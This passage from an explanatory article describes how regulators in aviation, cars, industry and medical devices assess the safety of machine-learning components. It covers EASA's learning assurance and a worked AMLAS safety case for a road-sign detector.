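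Supporters of machine learning can correctly reply that nobody has shown by testing that rule-based software meets the target either, and both papers are about conventional software. Regulators judge level A programs acceptable because people have examined the design, the requirements and the tests, and because such software has a good record in service. They do not rely on a measured failure rate. Their judgement can be wrong, because a program can meet all its requirements and still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong, as with MCAS on the Boeing 737.

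The reply supports hand-written code more than it supports an image-recognition network, though. Engineers may reasonably believe that a few thousand lines of carefully reviewed code contain no faults, and that belief makes failure-free hours much stronger evidence of reliability. They cannot believe the same of a network that made mistakes on 3 percent of images in their own tests.

Small networks with a complete specification are closer to conventional code. Christensen and colleagues treat the check behind their Safety Nets as exhaustive testing against the requirements, because the original table is the specification.

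### What EASA asks for instead

EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which adds evidence about the data and the training to the usual evidence about the software. EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes vision systems for aircraft. Their *CoDANN II* (2021) traces the resulting W-shaped process to their 2020 project.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. The W adds a second V for learning:

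1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component, including the conditions in which it must work.
2. They collect, label and check the data.
3. They train the network and verify it on data that it has not seen.
4. They convert it for the aircraft's computer and verify it again.
5. They test it against the original requirements as part of the larger system.

Failures at any step can send them back to an earlier one.

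Under EASA's concept paper of March 2024, the operating domain needs measurable limits. For a network that finds runways, these might include distance, visibility and the angle of the sun, as well as camera properties such as brightness and blur from vibration. Engineers can give the network a narrower domain than the system around it, for example by excluding heavy rain, if they have another way to handle the excluded conditions. They may also train it on a slightly wider range of conditions than it will operate in, because this can improve its performance within the limits.

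The system also has to detect inputs outside the domain. The National Academies committee warns that a detector for fog or bad light may itself be a learned component that makes mistakes.

The data requirements partly make up for the missing links between requirements and code. Engineers must know where the data came from, how people labelled them and whether they represent the whole domain. They need separate data sets for training the network, choosing between versions and running the final test. If images from one landing appeared in the training set and the final test, the network could score well by memorising that landing.

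For generalisation, EASA wants a numerical limit on how badly the network could perform on new data. A textbook example is Hoeffding's inequality. With probability 1 − δ, if the network has an error rate e on m test images:

true error rate ≤ e + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

With 10,000 images, 50 errors and 95 percent confidence, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 percent. A million images would reduce the margin from 1.2 to 0.12 percentage points, still far above 10⁻⁹. The formula also requires the images to be independent samples of the conditions the aircraft will meet, which 10,000 frames from twenty landings are not.

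Robustness checks cover unusual or adverse conditions and small changes to the input, such as noise. The checks are hardest to pass when someone has deliberately altered the images. In 2025 the National Academies committee reported that the best networks got little more than 70 percent of images right on a standard test with deliberately altered images. Methods that prove robustness mathematically covered only narrow kinds of change and did not scale to large networks. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of producing this evidence.

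Where engineers cannot produce enough of it, they have to reduce the remaining risk elsewhere in the system.

### How far learned components have got

In its 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first accept learned components only up to level C, or level D if they learn from unlabelled data. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes develop a part to a lower level because an independent part protects against its failures. EASA does not yet allow this for parts inside a learned component. Adding an independent guard therefore apparently cannot make a network acceptable for a level A or B function, however much the guard improves the combined system.

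The clearest approval so far concerns a small network that Collins Aerospace built to suggest a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed more computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the FAA approved a method for showing that the network complies with existing regulations. Christensen and colleagues cite research demonstrations up to level C, including a network that classifies runway signs.

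Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first European approvals by the end of 2025. EASA (2026) lists none in its September summary of its AI work.

An international standard should eventually make approval more routine. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft from SAE International and EUROCAE, covers only networks that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. It applies up to level C for aircraft and up to SWAL 2, the second most critical of four levels, for air traffic software. EASA's 2024 paper excludes SWAL 2. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

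The FAA's more basic concern is that the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a network rather than on the finished product. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the network's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. This criticism seems fair because a careful process can still produce a bad network, although tests of the finished network have the limits described above.

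EASA's rules are also unfinished. EASA published its proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. It contains general specifications, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to each area of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that this work was still under way in September 2026. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a new concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and systems that act without a human present.

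These rules don't require a network to be safer than a rule-based design. EASA expects its proposal to "maintain the current level of safety", though the new concept paper may give some credit for improving it. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for a software level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic.

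### A safety case for a road-sign detector

Someone still has to explain why all this evidence shows that the system is safe. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, the University of York's method for doing this. Engineers use it to build a safety case, in which each claim is supported by narrower claims and ultimately by evidence. The paper's example is a network that finds road signs in a car's camera images. The network might miss a stop sign, misjudge a sign's position or confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one.

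Such a case might include the claim that, on urban roads, by day or night and in dry or wet weather, the network finds at least 99.9 percent (an invented figure) of stop signs early enough for the car to stop. Each of the six stages of AMLAS helps support this claim.

1. Scope: The engineers establish what depends on the network. In this car nothing else reports stop signs, so a miss could send the car into a junction at speed.
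2. Requirements: They make "early enough" measurable. At 15 m/s, a car braking at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 metres to stop. One second of processing adds 15 metres, so the network must report the sign from at least 52.5 metres away.
3. Data: They show that the images include faded, tilted and partly hidden signs in all the stated conditions, with correct labels.
4. Training: They record how they trained the network and why they chose this design.
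5. Verification: They test it on 3,000 approaches that it has not seen, and it misses none. With 95 percent confidence, it misses fewer than 0.1 percent.
6. Deployment: They show that it performs equally well on the car's own camera and computer, and that the car notices a dirty lens.

A reviewer can now look for the weakest part. If only 200 of the 3,000 approaches took place on wet nights, the evidence for those conditions supports a miss rate below 1.5 percent, not below 0.1 percent. The engineers would have to collect more data or exclude wet nights from the operating domain.

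The component may also perform as claimed but still not be safe enough. A car that passes 20 stop signs a day and misses one in a thousand would miss one every 50 days. The engineers would probably need a second source of information, such as a map of stop signs.

### Cars, factories and medical devices

Outside aviation, makers must also show that a system is acceptably safe, but only some medical devices have to match an existing product.

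| Field | What the maker has to show | Must it beat a rule-based design? |
|---|---|---|
| European aviation | A sound process, and performance that maintains current safety | No |
| Cars | A sound process and an acceptable remaining risk | No |
| Industrial equipment | A sound process suited to the required safety level | No |
| US medical devices, usual route | Equivalence to a device already on the market | No, but it may have to match one |
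| US medical devices, highest risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | No |

ACAS X was compared directly with the older rules because the committees that approved it were considering a replacement for TCAS II, not because a general software standard required it.

Carmakers use three main standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a programming error or a failed chip. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough, which describes Uber's software in Tempe when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI, including training data and monitoring after release. Under ISO 21448, carmakers choose a criterion for acceptable risk, such as being at least as safe as an existing system or a human driver. A carmaker could therefore compare a neural network with an existing rule-based system,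 but the standard doesn't require it.

These are industry standards, not laws. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for "Challenges of AI Implementation"* (2026) lists recommended requirements for AI in regulated vehicle safety systems, including test thresholds and checks throughout a vehicle's life.

Factories and process plants use IEC 61508, a general standard on which several industries have based their own. It has four safety levels, and at the highest, a function that operates continuously may fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours. As in aviation, engineers can calculate such rates for hardware that wears out but have to rely on development methods for software. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at the top three levels. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is less restrictive. It separates AI technology into three groups: technology that can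 meet existing safety standards, technology that needs extra measures, and technology for which no adequate measures are known.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical devices by comparing them with a similar device already on the market. The maker has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one, and that any new technology does not raise different questions of safety. A learned program for reading electrocardiograms has to match an older rule-based program if the maker chooses one as the comparison, but it may never be compared with one if the maker chooses another learned program. Makers can often use stored recordings as evidence, so clearance doesn't necessarily mean that patients did better.

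The FDA also lets a maker release updates to a model without a new application each time, if the updates follow a plan the FDA has approved. The plan describes how the maker will retrain the model and test the new version. Aviation regulators do not yet offer this option.
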